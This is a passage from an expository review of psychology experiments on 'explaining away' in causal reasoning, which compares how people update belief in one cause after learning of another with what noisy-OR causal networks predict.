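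Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado's experiments are about what happens before explaining away can begin. In the screening example, finding the harmless condition should lower the probability of the disease from 25% back to about 5%. Someone who ignored the positive result would already put it at about 5%, so their estimate would not drop. An experimenter who measured only the drop would think this person had failed to discount, when the error was failing to raise the probability after the positive result. But once the harmless condition is confirmed, the same zero-sum belief could lead people to discount too much, since they might conclude that the disease must be absent.

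The mistake can also affect which evidence people look for. In *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019) asked 178 people to choose between a test with two possible causes (the shared test) and a test with only one. In one version, both tests detected the target about 80% of the time, but the shared test was better because it gave fewer false alarms. It gave them in about 9% of other cases, mostly because of the second cause, compared with 20% for the alternative. Across this version and one in which the alternative was much more accurate, people chose the shared test 23% of the time. A model using each person's own estimates of the priors would have selected it 67% of the time.

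But people's dislike of shared evidence doesn't explain all their choices. When each cause had a prior of .5, the model selected the test with a single cause 96% of the time, while people chose it only 59% of the time. They seem to have paid too little attention to how common the second cause was, so they sometimes avoided the shared test and sometimes accepted it too readily.

### Which results concern explaining away?

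The table gives the probabilities, if any, that each experiment compared. A and B are the two causes, and E is the effect.

| Evidence | What people judged | Probabilities compared |
|---|---|---|
| Shaklee and Fischhoff, second experiment | Whether a cause was present | P(A\|E) and P(A\|E,B) |
| Shaklee and Fischhoff, first and third experiments | Whether a cause known to be present contributed | None about presence |
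| Rosenfield and Stephan | How much each cause affected Bob | None about presence |
| Essay experiments with free and assigned writers | Whether the writer agreed with the essay | P(A\|E, not B) and P(A\|E,B) |
| Leddo, Abelson and Gross | Whether two reasons were likelier than one | P(A,B\|E) and P(A\|E) |
| Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado | Whether evidence supported a claim | P(A) and P(A\|E) |

Only Shaklee and Fischhoff's second experiment and the essay experiments directly test the ordering in the strict definition, and each tests only part of it. Both suggest that people usually discount in the right direction. Neither can show whether people discount too much or too little unless researchers also measure what participants believe about the causes, as Morris and Larrick did.

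## Do people change their belief in the right direction when causes are described in words?

A simple way to test explaining away is to describe two causes of an effect, reveal that one of them occurred, and ask whether the other is now more likely, less likely or equally likely. This doesn't require exact priors or causal powers. If the causes are independent and combine by a noisy-OR, the correct answer is "less likely" when people know the effect occurred and "equally likely" when they don't know whether it did. A good test needs both situations, because someone who answers "less likely" in both isn't explaining away.

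### When people don't know whether the effect occurred

Ali, Chater and Oaksford (2011) built such a test from pairs of "if" sentences, and Hall and colleagues repeated it with 40 students in London. In one story, you are waiting in town for a friend who is driving there. Either an accident or road works on the main road would hold him up in a traffic jam. In one version, he messages you that he is stuck in a jam. You wonder whether there has been an accident, then remember the road works. Is an accident now more, equally or less likely? In the other version, you have arrived early and don't know whether he is in a jam.

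Other stories had one cause with two effects, such as chickenpox causing spots and fever. In these stories, learning that one effect is present should make people think the other is more likely only if they don't already know whether the cause is present.

The experiment compared causal networks with the theory of mental models, which holds that people reason by listing the possibilities that fit what they know. For example, if people know that a blown fuse or a power cut would put the lights out, five possibilities fit. The lights may be out with both causes, with only a blown fuse, with only a power cut or with neither, or they may be on with neither.

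If people treat these five possibilities as equally likely, they should do the opposite of what a causal network requires. When they don't know whether the lights are out, learning that a fuse has blown should raise their probability of a power cut from .40 to .50, because there is a power cut in two of the five possibilities and in one of the two with a blown fuse. When they know the lights are out, four possibilities remain, and the probability of a power cut is .50 whether or not a fuse has blown.

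| Story | What people know | Causal network | Five equal possibilities | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes | Effect occurred | Less likely | No change | Less likely |
| Two causes | Effect unknown | No change | More likely | Less likely |
| Two effects | Cause present | No change | No change | More likely |
| Two effects | Cause unknown | More likely | More likely | More likely |

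Hall and colleagues scored "less likely" as −1, "equally likely" as 0 and "more likely" as +1. Students' average score was well below zero when they knew that the effect had occurred (d = 2.30, where d is the average divided by a measure of how much people varied) and nearly as far below zero when they didn't know (d = 1.91). The difference was not statistically significant. These values of d match the formula for two separate groups, but the usual formula for one group gives 1.14 and .94, which are still large.

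Hall and colleagues saw this as qualified support for causal networks, since only the networks predict that people will treat two causes differently from two effects. But the results are weak evidence of explaining away, because the students may have given the correct answer about the traffic jam for the same reason they gave the wrong one when they knew nothing about a jam.

Mental model theory did no better. Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed it, objected that people needn't treat every possibility as equally likely. Hall and colleagues answered that the theory then predicts discounting only if people happen to choose the right probabilities, and doesn't explain why they would.

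People might also assume that nothing else could have put the lights out. This removes the possibility that the lights are out when neither cause is present, and counting the remaining four possibilities gives the same directions as the causal network. Hall and colleagues reject this version because other participants thought that the effect could occur without a given cause. That finding doesn't rule it out, since a power cut could put the lights out without a blown fuse. But this version also fails to explain why students answered "less likely" when they didn't know about the effect.

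### Were people ignoring the effect?

To answer the question about the accident, a student has to judge its probability before remembering the road works, hold that in mind, judge it again and compare the two. Hall and colleagues suggested that people might make this easier by ignoring the effect. They would remember two causes only as "one or the other, but not both", and two effects only as "both together". The researchers called this shallow encoding. It would make people lower their belief in a cause and raise their belief in an effect whatever else they knew, as the students did.

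To test this idea, their second experiment instead gave 28 students pairs of causes that the effect needs together, such as water and light for a growing plant. If people remember only "water and light", learning that someone watered the plant should make light seem much more likely, whether or not they know that the plant grew. In a causal network with conjunctive causes, learning about the water should make light more likely only if they also know that the plant grew.

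The students' answers rose far less than the shallow encoding account predicts. They were much closer to "equally likely" than the answers about two effects in the first experiment were. The students' average score was slightly above zero when they knew that the effect had occurred, and not reliably different from zero when they didn't know whether it had.

Hall and colleagues concluded that shallow encoding was wrong and that causal networks had predicted the results, but the second conclusion has weaker support. The rise with a known effect only just reached significance. Its reported d of .79 narrowly exceeds the threshold of .75 set when the study was planned, but the formula for one group gives .39. Accounting for whether students knew about the effect also didn't improve the statistical model's fit. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people remember causes as a bare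 "and" or "or", but it doesn't show that they were using the effect.

Hall and colleagues deliberately used causes that were almost necessary for the effect, which made it hard to show whether people change their belief in the right direction. For example, anyone who knows that a plant grew is already sure that it had light, so a causal network predicts little or no change in that belief in either condition.

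Alternatively, people may have thought the causes tended to exclude each other. Few people turn on a sprinkler in the rain, so rain makes a sprinkler less likely to be on even when nobody knows whether the grass is wet. The same could apply to a story about a silent stereo that had either blown a fuse or come unplugged, since an unplugged stereo is unlikely to blow a fuse. But Hall and colleagues point out that other stories give no reason to think the causes exclude each other. A broken-down car and oversleeping can each make someone late for work, and it is hard to see why one would make the other less likely.

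### The same mistake in other experiments

Hall (2022), in *Discounting and Augmenting in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, reports seven more experiments, with 363 people recruited online. Each person chose a direction for some questions, and for others rated how likely a cause was before and after learning about the other cause. On the direction questions, 46% to 76% of answers were correct, depending on the experiment, when people knew that the effect had occurred. When they didn't know whether it had occurred, only 30% to 43% were correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

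People appeared to reason somewhat better about two causes when they gave ratings than when they chose a direction. In all seven experiments, ratings fell clearly when people knew that the effect had occurred, and fell less when they did not, which suggests that people take some account of the effect. The type of question mattered even more in stories with two effects of a known cause, where the correct answer is no change. In those stories, 61% to 74% of the pairs of ratings were correct (Hall counted small differences as no change), compared with 26% to 48% of the choices of direction.

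It isn't clear why choosing a direction is harder. In the last experiment, Hall presented the information in two steps and reminded people of everything they knew just before they answered. Even so, only 40% of their answers were correct when they didn't know about the effect. Having to compare two judgments can't be the whole explanation either, because children made the same mistake without comparing anything. In a 2010 experiment that Hall describes, Ali and colleagues showed children aged 6 to 8 a wooden box with a picture of a flower that sparkled when there was sun or water. The children rated how likely one cause was by pointing to a scale before and after learning about the other. They lowered their ratings even when a scarf hid the flower.

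### Choosing between two cases

Everyday stories make it hard to know what people assume about the causes. The psychologist Bob Rehder avoided this problem by teaching people relationships they had no strong reason to expect. In *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning* (2006), he taught some participants that high interest rates cause low retirement savings and others that they cause high retirement savings, so any existing beliefs about the economy should roughly cancel out.

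Participants chose which of two economies was more likely to have, for example, low retirement savings. Both had high interest rates, and one was also known to have a small trade deficit, another effect of high interest rates. The deficit should have made no difference, but people tended to choose the economy that had it. This is a Markov violation, the mistake of treating two variables as related when the causal graph makes them independent. People made it slightly more often when they had to justify their choices, and much more often when Rehder removed the option "equally likely".

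*Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* (Rehder, 2014) used the same kind of comparison in five experiments, including some in which two causes shared an effect. People did not reliably explain away. According to Hall, they were more likely to treat one cause as a sign of the other than to discount it. Many of Rehder's participants didn't lower their belief in a cause at all, or raised it, whereas the students in London had lowered theirs too readily.

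The averages hide large differences between people. About a quarter of the participants made about 60% of the mistakes in which people treated variables as simply going together, roughly four and a half times as many per person as everyone else. An average of "equally likely" therefore may not reflect what anyone in the group thought. If half of a group explained away and the other half did the reverse, their choices would average out to no preference.

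Cruz and colleagues describe Rehder's own explanation in similar terms. On average, participants tended to judge a cause equally likely with or without the other cause, whether the effect was absent or present. Under the noisy-OR, this is correct only when the effect is absent. Rehder suggested that some people were following the network and others were relying on associations. Cruz and colleagues also note that he gave no information about how common the causes were. Someone who assumed they were very common could reasonably have seen almost no difference between a cause's probability with and without the other cause. That could justify answering "equally likely", but not believing that one independent cause made the other more likely.

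### The mosquito experiment

Cruz and colleagues did state how common the causes were. They asked people online to imagine a group of islands where three types of mosquito (Reb, Mar and Murb) spread a disease called Ling fever. For each type, a person had a 70% chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito in any given month. A Reb bite caused the fever 90% of the time, a Mar bite 50% and a Murb bite 10%, and nothing else caused it. A purple rash appeared in 90% of people with the fever and 10% of people without it.

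Each question began with evidence about whether an islander had the fever: the islander had it, didn't have it, had the rash or didn't have the rash. Participants then learned whether a Mar mosquito had bitten the islander and said whether this made a Reb bite more likely, less likely or neither. Other questions swapped Reb and Mar. Cruz and colleagues recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of the 37 who passed their checks for attention, speed and English. Each person answered two questions per condition, which gave 74 answers in each of the eight conditions.

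The table shows how many percentage points belief should have moved on average under the noisy-OR. The counts follow from the ratios that Cruz and colleagues report. For the two conditions with a rash, they give a drop of 4.6 points and a rise of 11, but those figures start from the probability for a confirmed fever. The figures in the table start from the probability for a rash.

| Evidence | The other bite | Correct change | "Lower" | "Same" | "Higher" |
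|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Found | −3.9 | 26 | 42 | 6 |
| Fever | Ruled out | +16.1 | 1 | 24 | 49 |
| Rash | Found | −3.3 | 28 | 40 | 6 |
| Rash | Ruled out | +12.3 | 8 | 24 | 42 |
| No fever | Found | 0 | 31 | 37 | 6 |
| No fever | Ruled out | 0 | 24 | 32 | 18 |
| No rash | Found | +4.1 | 40 | 29 | 5 |
| No rash | Ruled out | −3.9 | 20 | 39 | 15 |

When an islander had the fever and tests ruled out one bite, two-thirds of the answers were correctly "higher", and only one answer was "lower". When tests found a bite, most people said that nothing had changed. Only 26 answers were correctly "lower", about as many as if people had chosen among the three options at random, but only 6 were "higher", so they weren't choosing at random.

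Cruz and colleagues suggest that a change of about 4 points was too small for people to notice or care about, whereas a change of 16 points was not. The drop was small mainly because the priors were high. If each mosquito had bitten 10% of people instead of 70%, with everything else the same, learning that one mosquito had bitten someone with the fever should have lowered belief that the other had bitten them too by about 37 points on average. An experiment with those priors would show whether people answer "lower" when the correct drop is large.

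However, the size of the change can't explain all the answers. When there was no rash and tests found a bite, belief should have risen, also by only about 4 points, but most people answered "lower".

After tests found a bite, people answered "lower" 26 times if the islander had the fever and 31 times if the islander did not. So they were no more likely to lower their belief when there was a fever to explain, much like the students who discounted an accident without knowing whether there was a traffic jam. After tests ruled out a bite, people answered "higher" 49 times if the islander had the fever but only 18 times if the islander did not. These answers depended on the fever, so they are much better evidence of causal reasoning than the "lower" answers.

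### What should people say when the effect is absent?

If someone doesn't have the fever, finding one bite doesn't change the probability of another under the noisy-OR. "Same" was the most common answer in both conditions, but many people gave a different answer. When tests found a bite, 31 of the 74 answers were "lower".

Cruz and colleagues suggest that some people may not have assumed that the mosquitoes acted independently. The instructions didn't say whether they did. In practice questions, people estimated the probability of two bites together. If each bite has a probability of 70%, any answer from 40% to 70% is consistent with some relation between the bites, but only 49% is consistent with independence. People's answers were consistent with some relation far more often than chance, but they matched independence hardly more often than chance. This is only a hint that people doubted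 independence, because someone who assumed it could still have multiplied incorrectly.

Cruz and colleagues predict that either of two kinds of dependence between bites would make "lower" the right answer when tests find a bite in someone without the fever, but under the odds-ratio formula this holds for only one of them. If bites strengthen each other, so that two together cause the fever more often than the noisy-OR implies, the right answer is "lower". If bites are correlated, so that people with one bite are more likely to have another, the right answer is "higher".

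We can check this with the Reb and Mar mosquitoes. Under the noisy-OR, someone without the fever has a .19 probability of a Reb bite, whether or not a test shows a Mar bite. Suppose instead that bites from both cause the fever 99% of the time rather than 95%. The probability of a Reb bite in someone without the fever is then .12, and it falls to .04 if a test shows a Mar bite. Two bites would almost certainly have caused the fever, so someone without it is unlikely to have had both.

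Suppose instead that the bites combine by the noisy-OR but are correlated, so that 60% of people have both rather than 49%. The probability of a Reb bite in someone without the fever is then .14, and it rises to .38 if a test finds a Mar bite. The bites are still correlated among people without the fever, so finding one makes the other more likely.

The "lower" answers therefore can't be evidence that people thought the bites tended to occur together. People may have thought the bites strengthened each other, but this doesn't fit all the answers. Anyone who lowers their belief when a test finds a bite should raise it, at least slightly, when a test rules the bite out. Only 18 answers were "higher" when tests ruled out a bite, so at least 13 of the 31 "lower" answers had no matching rise.

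### When one piece of evidence undermines another

People did worst when the islander had no rash and tests found a bite. As with the patient who was not shivering, finding one cause should make the other slightly more likely. The lack of a rash lowers the probability of a Reb bite from .70 to .37, and finding a Mar bite should then raise it to .40. Only 5 of the 74 answers were "higher", and 40 were "lower".

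Believing that the bites strengthened each other wouldn't justify this. Even if two bites together always caused the fever, finding one would make the other very slightly more likely. "Lower" would be correct if the bites seldom occurred together, for instance because the mosquitoes lived in different places. But then people should have become more confident of one bite when the other was ruled out, and only 15 answers in that condition were "higher."

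Cruz and colleagues compare the mistake to people's trouble with double negatives in logic, such as seeing that "not not-A" means A. Here, participants had to see that a bite weakened the evidence against a fever, and then work out what this implied about the other bite. This difficulty could explain part of the result, but people also answered "lower" 26 to 31 times in the other three conditions in which tests found a bite. Many of the 40 answers may therefore reflect the same tendency to doubt one cause after hearing of another, regardless of the evidence about the effect. Cruz and colleagues did not expect the result and say that it needs replicating.

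## Do people change their belief by the right amount when they have the numbers?

Some experimenters give participants the information they need to explain away by the right amount. They show participants a series of cases, give them a list of cases, or state the probabilities. Few had done so when Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie reviewed the field in *Reasoning About Causal Relationships* (2014). Rottman and Hastie concluded that people often make causal inferences accurately but have trouble explaining away.

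Most of these studies measure the gap between a cause's probability when its rival is absent and its probability when the rival is present. This gap is the drop and the rise added together. In the fever example, it is .48 minus .12, or 36 percentage points.

### Learning from cases

Rottman and Hastie asked 51 University of Chicago students to imagine they were physiologists studying, for example, how the gut absorbs water, protein and fructose. They showed the students a diagram of which two variables caused the third and told them that nothing else mattered. The students then saw data on 32 people, one person at a time, with a plus or minus sign to show whether each variable was high or low.

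Each cause was high in half of the people, whether or not the other was. The effect was high in 6 of the 8 people with both causes high, 4 of the 8 with only the first high, 4 of the 8 with only the second high and none of the 8 with neither high. So the effect was high in 14 people, and each cause was high in 10 of them. Among those 14, a given cause was high in 6 of the 10 people whose other cause was high, and in all 4 of the rest.

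The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have the cause, and earned 8 cents for each answer that was as close to correct as the scale allowed.

| What students knew about the rival cause | Correct probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | .60 | .70 |
| Unknown | .71 | .59 |
| Absent | 1 | .69 |

The students should have lowered their estimates by 11 points when they learned that the rival was present, but they raised them by 11 points. The gap between the first and last rows should have been 40 points, but it averaged 1 point in the wrong direction.

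These students' errors can't be explained by a belief that the causes were related. When they knew nothing about the effect, they put the probability of one cause at .52 if the other was present and .51 if it was absent, which is almost exactly right.

The three averages are also inconsistent with each other. The middle one should lie between the other two, but it is about 10 points below both. People who each reasoned coherently could in principle produce these averages, but only if they disagreed with each other about the causes.

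In a further experiment in Rottman and Hastie's *Do People Reason Rationally About Causally Related Events?* (2016), each cause had a prior of .25. Derringer and Rottman's *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures* (2018) gives the correct gap in this experiment as .67 and the average gap as .17. So people did explain away when the causes were rarer, but by only about a quarter of the right amount.

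In this experiment, people treated the causes as related and so, by Tešić's calculation, had no reason to lower their estimates when they learned that the rival was present. The calculation appears to be mistaken. His figures (.54 with the rival unknown and .55 with it present) and the gap of .67 both fit causes with a power of .5 and no leak. Without a leak, ruling out the rival makes the other cause certain. The probability with the rival unknown must then lie between .55 and 1, so it can't be .54.

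If people held the same beliefs about both causes, each cause should have the same probability, p, when the effect is known but neither cause has been observed. A cause has probability .55 if its rival is present and is certain if its rival is absent, so p = .55p + (1 − p), which gives .69. (The .54 seems to be the probability of one cause and the .55 that of the other, with different priors for the two.) People should therefore have lowered their estimates by 14 points, but they lowered them by 2, from .58 to .56. The correct drop would have been 27 points if they had not believed the causes were related.

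### Causes that come in amounts

People might find explaining away easier with quantities. Suppose a child's IQ were the average of the parents' IQs. If the mother's is 120 and the child's is 100, the father's must be 80. Even someone who couldn't do the sum might see that the father's IQ must be lower than the child's, because the mother's is higher.

Rottman and Hastie tested this with another 50 students, who saw 32 cases in which each variable had a value from 0 to 100. The values averaged 50 and had a standard deviation of 20. Each cause had a correlation of 2/3 with the effect and none with the other cause. The best estimate of A is then

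A = 50 + 1.2 × (E − 50) − .8 × (B − 50)

The −.8 weight on the other cause represents explaining away. When the effect is 70, the best estimate of A is 74 if the other cause is 50, but only 50 if the other cause is 80.

The students did explain away this time. As a group, they gave the other cause a weight between −.42 and −.14 (95% confidence interval), so at best they explained away about half as much as they should have. When the weight was calculated separately for each student, the median was −.44. A student who used that weight and did everything else correctly would have estimated 61 in the last example instead of 50. Only 5 of the 50 students had a weight more negative than −.8. The weight the students as a group gave the effect was between .87 and 1.20, which is close to correct.

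Unlike the students who saw plus and minus signs, these students thought the causes were related. When they didn't know the effect, they raised their estimate of one cause by .23 to .48 points for every point by which the other was higher. The right amount was zero. If the causes have a correlation of ρ with each other and r with the effect, the correct weight for the other cause is

(ρ − r²) / (1 − r²)

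With ρ at zero and r at 2/3, this is −.8. With ρ at .35, the middle of the students' range, it is only −.17, which falls inside the interval for the weight they used. So their answers were roughly consistent with each other, but they misjudged the relation between the causes, even though they had just seen 32 cases in which there was none.

According to Rottman and Hastie, Sussman and Oppenheimer's *A Causal Model Theory of Judgment* (2011), an earlier study of quantities, also found too little explaining away. But its participants had no information about how strong the causes were, so it is hard to say how much they should have explained away.

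### When a correct causal model makes answers worse

People who see cases one at a time have to remember them. In *Failures of Explaining Away and Screening Off in Described Versus Experienced Causal Learning Scenarios*, Rehder and Waldmann (2017) instead put 27 cases on a sheet. In their collider experiment, 144 students received the sheet, a description of which variables caused which, or both. The description gave no probabilities. The variables were economic, such as interest rates and retirement savings.

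The effect occurred in 14 of the cases on the sheet. Three of these had both causes, five had only the first, five had only the second and one had neither. The correct answers are therefore

P(A|E,B) = 3/8 = .38

P(A|E) = 8/14 = .57

P(A|E, not B) = 5/6 = .83

The correct gap is therefore .46. Students explained away most when they had only the sheet and least when they had only the description. Derringer and Rottman report gaps of about .25 and .15 in two of the conditions. These are presumably the two groups with the sheet, since only they had the figures behind the .46. If so, the gap of about .25 belongs to the students who had only the sheet.

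The weak result for the description alone isn't very puzzling, since those students had no figures for the priors or the powers, and a small change may have been correct. It is much stranger that students with the sheet did worse when they also had the description. The description accurately presented the two causes as separate and each able to produce the effect. That should have helped anyone unsure how to interpret the sheet, where only six cases had the effect without the rival cause. At worst, students could have ignored the description and used the sheet.

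The description may have prompted students to reason from the arrows, and they may be bad at this. Rehder and Waldmann themselves proposed a "rich-get-richer" principle: when people know that one factor is present, they expect the others to be present too.

The other possibility is that students with only the sheet weren't reasoning about causes. They could answer the question about a present rival by finding the eight cases with the effect and the rival, and counting how many also had the other cause. This requires no understanding of explaining away. Not all of them can have counted accurately on every question, or the gap would have been close to .46. But if just over half had counted correctly and the rest had seen no difference, the average gap would have been .25.

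Derringer and Rottman's own experiment helps separate these possibilities, because its participants had neither a causal model nor a sheet. The 230 participants, recruited online, learned about the features of fictional microbes, such as the colour of the cytoplasm and the length of the cilia. They saw 55 to 58 microbes one at a time, guessed a feature of each, and then saw whether they were right. Nobody told them whether or how the features were related.

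Two of the sets of microbes followed the pattern of a collider. In the first, each "cause" had a prior of about .4, and the average gap was .09, compared with a correct gap of .35. In the second, the priors were about .13, and the average gap was .03, compared with a correct gap of .46. Neither average gap was reliably different from zero.

So having no causal model was not enough to make people explain away well. I'd guess that counting explains a good part of why Rehder and Waldmann's sheet helped, but the two experiments differed in other ways. For instance, the online participants had to discover whether long or short cilia went with a blue cytoplasm. A better test would be to take the sheet away before the questions and see whether people who had also read the description still did worse.

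### Stated probabilities

Liefgreen and colleagues told 197 participants about coins tossed in separate rooms and a light bulb that turned on if at least one coin landed heads. They stated each coin's probability of heads, so participants didn't have to learn anything from cases. After each new piece of information, they asked participants whether it made heads more or less likely and what the probability now was.

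With two fair coins, seeing the bulb lit raises each coin's probability of heads from .50 to .67. Learning that the other coin landed heads lowers it back to .50. Participants should therefore have lowered their estimate for each coin by 17 points, but on average they raised one by 1 point and lowered the other by 1 point.

Participants did better with coins that rarely landed heads. In one group, the first coin had a .2 probability of heads and the second had a .1 probability. Learning that the bulb is lit raises these to .71 and .36, and learning that the other coin landed heads returns each to its original value. Participants lowered their estimates by 14 points for the first coin, when the correct drop was 51, and by 11 points for the second, when the correct drop was 26.

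The most surprising answers came when one of the two coins landed tails. Because the bulb was on, the other coin must have landed heads, so the correct answer was 100% and required no calculation. The average answer was only 77% in the group with fair coins and 78% in the other group.

Confusion about the set-up doesn't explain much of this. In the group with fair coins, every participant repeated the probabilities correctly, and 96% said that one coin's result gave no information about the other's when they didn't know whether the bulb was on. In the group with biased coins, 81% answered the independence question correctly, but only 47% gave the right probabilities, partly because some mixed up heads and tails.

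Many people made mistakes before they reached the question about explaining away. Only 6% of the fair-coin group and 43% of the biased-coin group said that the lit bulb made heads more likely for both coins. Someone who didn't raise their estimate after seeing the lit bulb has no increase to reverse when they learn that the other coin landed heads. In three of the four groups, people who answered these earlier questions correctly also did better on the later ones.

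Liefgreen and colleagues report that 76% of the group with fair coins and 38% of the group with biased coins stayed at the stated probabilities, possibly because they thought the questions were about the coins' fixed tendency to land heads. But some of that 76% must have changed their answer when the other coin landed tails, because the average answer was above 62%, the highest it could have been if they had all stayed at 50%.

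### Adding a third coin and a second bulb

Two more groups had three coins and two bulbs. The first bulb turned on if the first or second coin landed heads, and the second bulb turned on if the second or third coin landed heads.

In the group with fair coins, participants who knew only that the first bulb was on should have lowered their estimates for the second coin by 17 points. They lowered them by 6, slightly more than the people with two fair coins had. In the other group, the second coin had a .2 probability of heads and the other coins had a .1 probability. Participants in this group should have lowered their estimates by 51 points, but they also lowered them by only 6. The benefit of rarer causes largely disappeared in the larger network.

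If both bulbs are on, explaining away can also pass along the chain, as in the example of Harry's cold and the dog next door. If the first coin landed heads, that accounts for the first bulb, so the second coin is less likely to have landed heads. But something must have turned on the second bulb, so the third coin is more likely to have landed heads. Its probability of heads rises from .60 to .67 with fair coins, and from .13 to .36 with the rarer probabilities.

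Both questions about the direction of these chained changes were answered correctly by 4% of participants with fair coins and 8% of the others, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. Participants also did badly on the ordinary questions about direction, where 6% and 4% answered all three correctly, so the chain may not have been what made the questions hard.

### Is the shortfall special to explaining away?

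In many causal problems, people give answers that are too weak. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists "conservative inferences" as a known error alongside failures to explain away. If people pull all their estimates towards the middle of the scale, the gap between those estimates will be too small even if they understand explaining away.

In Derringer and Rottman's first collider set, the correct probability of the effect was .77 with one cause known to be present and .89 with both. Participants' average answers were .63 and .69, about half as far from .50 as they should have been. Halving the correct gap of .35 would give about .17, but the observed gap was .09. A general tendency to give weak answers therefore explains a good deal of the shortfall in this set, but not all of it.

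The scale can also make people look worse than they are. When the correct answer is 1, as it is whenever a rival is ruled out in the coin experiment, every mistake lowers the average, so even a careful group that made occasional slips would seem to explain away too little. But this can't fully explain the shortfall either, because people did no better on Derringer and Rottman's second collider set, where the correct answers were .17 and .63, well away from the top of the scale.

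People may find colliders no harder than other structures. Derringer and Rottman included a third set of microbes in which one outer feature was almost irrelevant to the other once the middle feature was known, as in a chain or a common-cause structure. The correct answers were .83 when the almost irrelevant feature was present and .80 when it was absent, but participants' averages were .75 and .52. Rottman and Hastie's students made the same mistake with chains, answering .78 and .59 when both answers should have been .75. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher answers on average when the irrelevant variable was present.

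People respond to some of the things that should matter. In Rottman and Hastie's experiments, and among Liefgreen and colleagues' participants with two coins, the gap was larger when the causes were rarer. Tešić reports that Morris and Larrick's participants also correctly lowered their belief less when they learned that the causes tended to occur together. With three coins, however, the gap was about the same for fair and biased coins, although it should have been much larger for the biased ones. The gap should also have been larger for Derringer and Rottman's second collider set than for their first, but it was smaller.

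Every row of the table except the last shows the difference between a cause's probability when the other cause is absent and when it is present. The last row shows the weight given to the other cause. For three coins, the second bulb was also on in the question where the first coin landed tails, but this doesn't affect the correct answer, which is 1 either way.

| Study | Format | Correct change | Observed change |
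|---|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Hastie, priors of .5 | Causal model and cases one at a time | .40 | −.01 |
| Rottman and Hastie, priors of .25 | Causal model and cases one at a time | .67 | .17 |
| Rehder and Waldmann | Sheet of 27 cases, two conditions | .46 | About .15 and .25 |
| Derringer and Rottman, first collider set | Cases one at a time, no causal model | .35 | .09 |
| Derringer and Rottman, second collider set | Cases one at a time, no causal model | .46 | .03 |
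| Liefgreen and colleagues, two fair coins | Stated probabilities | .50 | .24 |
| Liefgreen and colleagues, two biased coins | Stated probabilities | .90 | .46 |
| Liefgreen and colleagues, three fair coins | Stated probabilities | .50 | .33 |
| Liefgreen and colleagues, three biased coins | Stated probabilities | .80 | .32 |
| Rottman and Hastie, quantities | Causal model and cases one at a time | −.80 | Between −.42 and −.14 |

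## Are people making a mistake or answering a different question?

People who explain away too little have made a mistake only if they understood the problem as the experimenter did. They may have imagined a different causal network, in which learning that one cause is present should lower the probability of the other only slightly, or taken "probability" to mean something that evidence about a single case can't change. Others may have accepted the problem as given but used a shortcut that works for some priors and fails for others. These possibilities predict different answers, so experiments can help distinguish them.

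### Adding to the causal story

Experimenters describe a few variables and expect people to ignore everything else, but people may not. Someone who reads the fever example might assume that crowded housing spreads both infections, so that one infection is evidence of the other. She might also assume that the infections reinforce each other, or that fevers have more causes than the doctor mentioned.

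The table shows how each addition would affect the probability of the virus when a test finds the bacterium. The shared background cause doubles the number of patients with both infections to 200. With reinforcement, the two infections together always cause a fever. The unmentioned causes raise the leak from .1 to .3.

| What the person adds | Fever unknown | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays at .10 | Stays at .02 | .35 to .12 |
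| A shared background cause | .10 to .20 | .02 to .05 | .37 to .23 |
| Reinforcement | Stays at .10 | .02 to 0 | .35 to .12 |
| More unmentioned causes | Stays at .10 | Stays at .02 | .21 to .11 |

Reinforcement hardly changes the drop here because two strong infections nearly always cause a fever even without it. Reinforcement could justify weak explaining away only if the causes were weak.

The idea that people assume a shared background cause has some support, because some people treat the causes as related before they know anything about the effect. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, re-examined the answers of 48 students who had read Rehder and Waldmann's description of the causes without seeing any data. When the students knew nothing about the effect, they thought one cause was more likely if the other was present. Rottman and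 Hastie's participants did the same when the causes had prior probabilities of .25 or varied in amount.

But people also explain away too little when they treat the causes as unrelated. Rottman and Hastie's students with priors of .5 judged the causes almost perfectly independent, yet they didn't explain away at all. In two experiments that Tešić reports, 88% to 95% of each group said that one cause told them nothing about the other, and most participants still explained away badly. His stories about coins, balls and dinner guests gave people little reason to connect the causes. He also asked whether the probability changed instead of asking for two numbers, which may have made independence easier to recognise. An assumed background cause shared by both causes is even harder to use as an explanation for the London students in Hall and colleagues' experiment. They lowered their belief in one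 cause when they learned of the other, even when they didn't know about the effect, and a shared background cause would have made them raise it.

Reinforcement has less support. It predicts that finding one cause will lower belief in the other when the effect is absent. Many of the mosquito answers went down in this case, but too few went up when tests ruled a bite out. The 48 students showed no explaining away when the effect was absent, which is what the noisy-OR requires.

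Unmentioned causes are harder to rule out. Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal network to each student's answers, using a rule slightly different from the noisy-OR. On average, the fitted prior for each cause was .53. The average strengths imply that the effect occurs about 95% of the time with both causes, 71% with one and 23% with neither. With these numbers, when the effect has occurred, the probability of one cause should be .78 if the other is absent and .60 if it is present, a gap of 18 points.

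*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) reports that the students' actual gap was about 10 points. Unmentioned causes could therefore account for much of the weakness in these answers, but probably not all of it. This explanation is also partly circular, because the researchers estimated the strengths from all the students' answers. These include the answers that showed weak explaining away, which make the causes look weaker and the leak larger.

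In Tešić's problems about coins and dinner guests, the effect never occurred without one of the listed causes, so unmentioned causes can't justify the answers people gave. Participants seem to have accepted that there were no other causes. When they learned that one cause was absent, 71% of participants in his first experiment correctly put the probability of the other at 100%, which would be wrong if something else could have produced the effect.

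### Beliefs about mechanisms

People also add to a causal story when they think about how a cause works. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) reviews research by Park and Sloman on one cause with two effects, and illustrates it with a smoker named Lisa. Once people know that Lisa smokes, learning that she has money troubles doesn't change how likely they think lung impairment is, but learning that she has damaged blood vessels makes them think it is more likely. In the simple graph, neither fact should matter, because smoking is the common cause and is already known.

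Park and Sloman's explanation is that people add the mechanism to the graph. Smoking harms both lungs and blood vessels by damaging cells, so Lisa's damaged vessels are evidence of cell damage. Smoking costs her money through a different mechanism, so her money troubles aren't evidence of cell damage.

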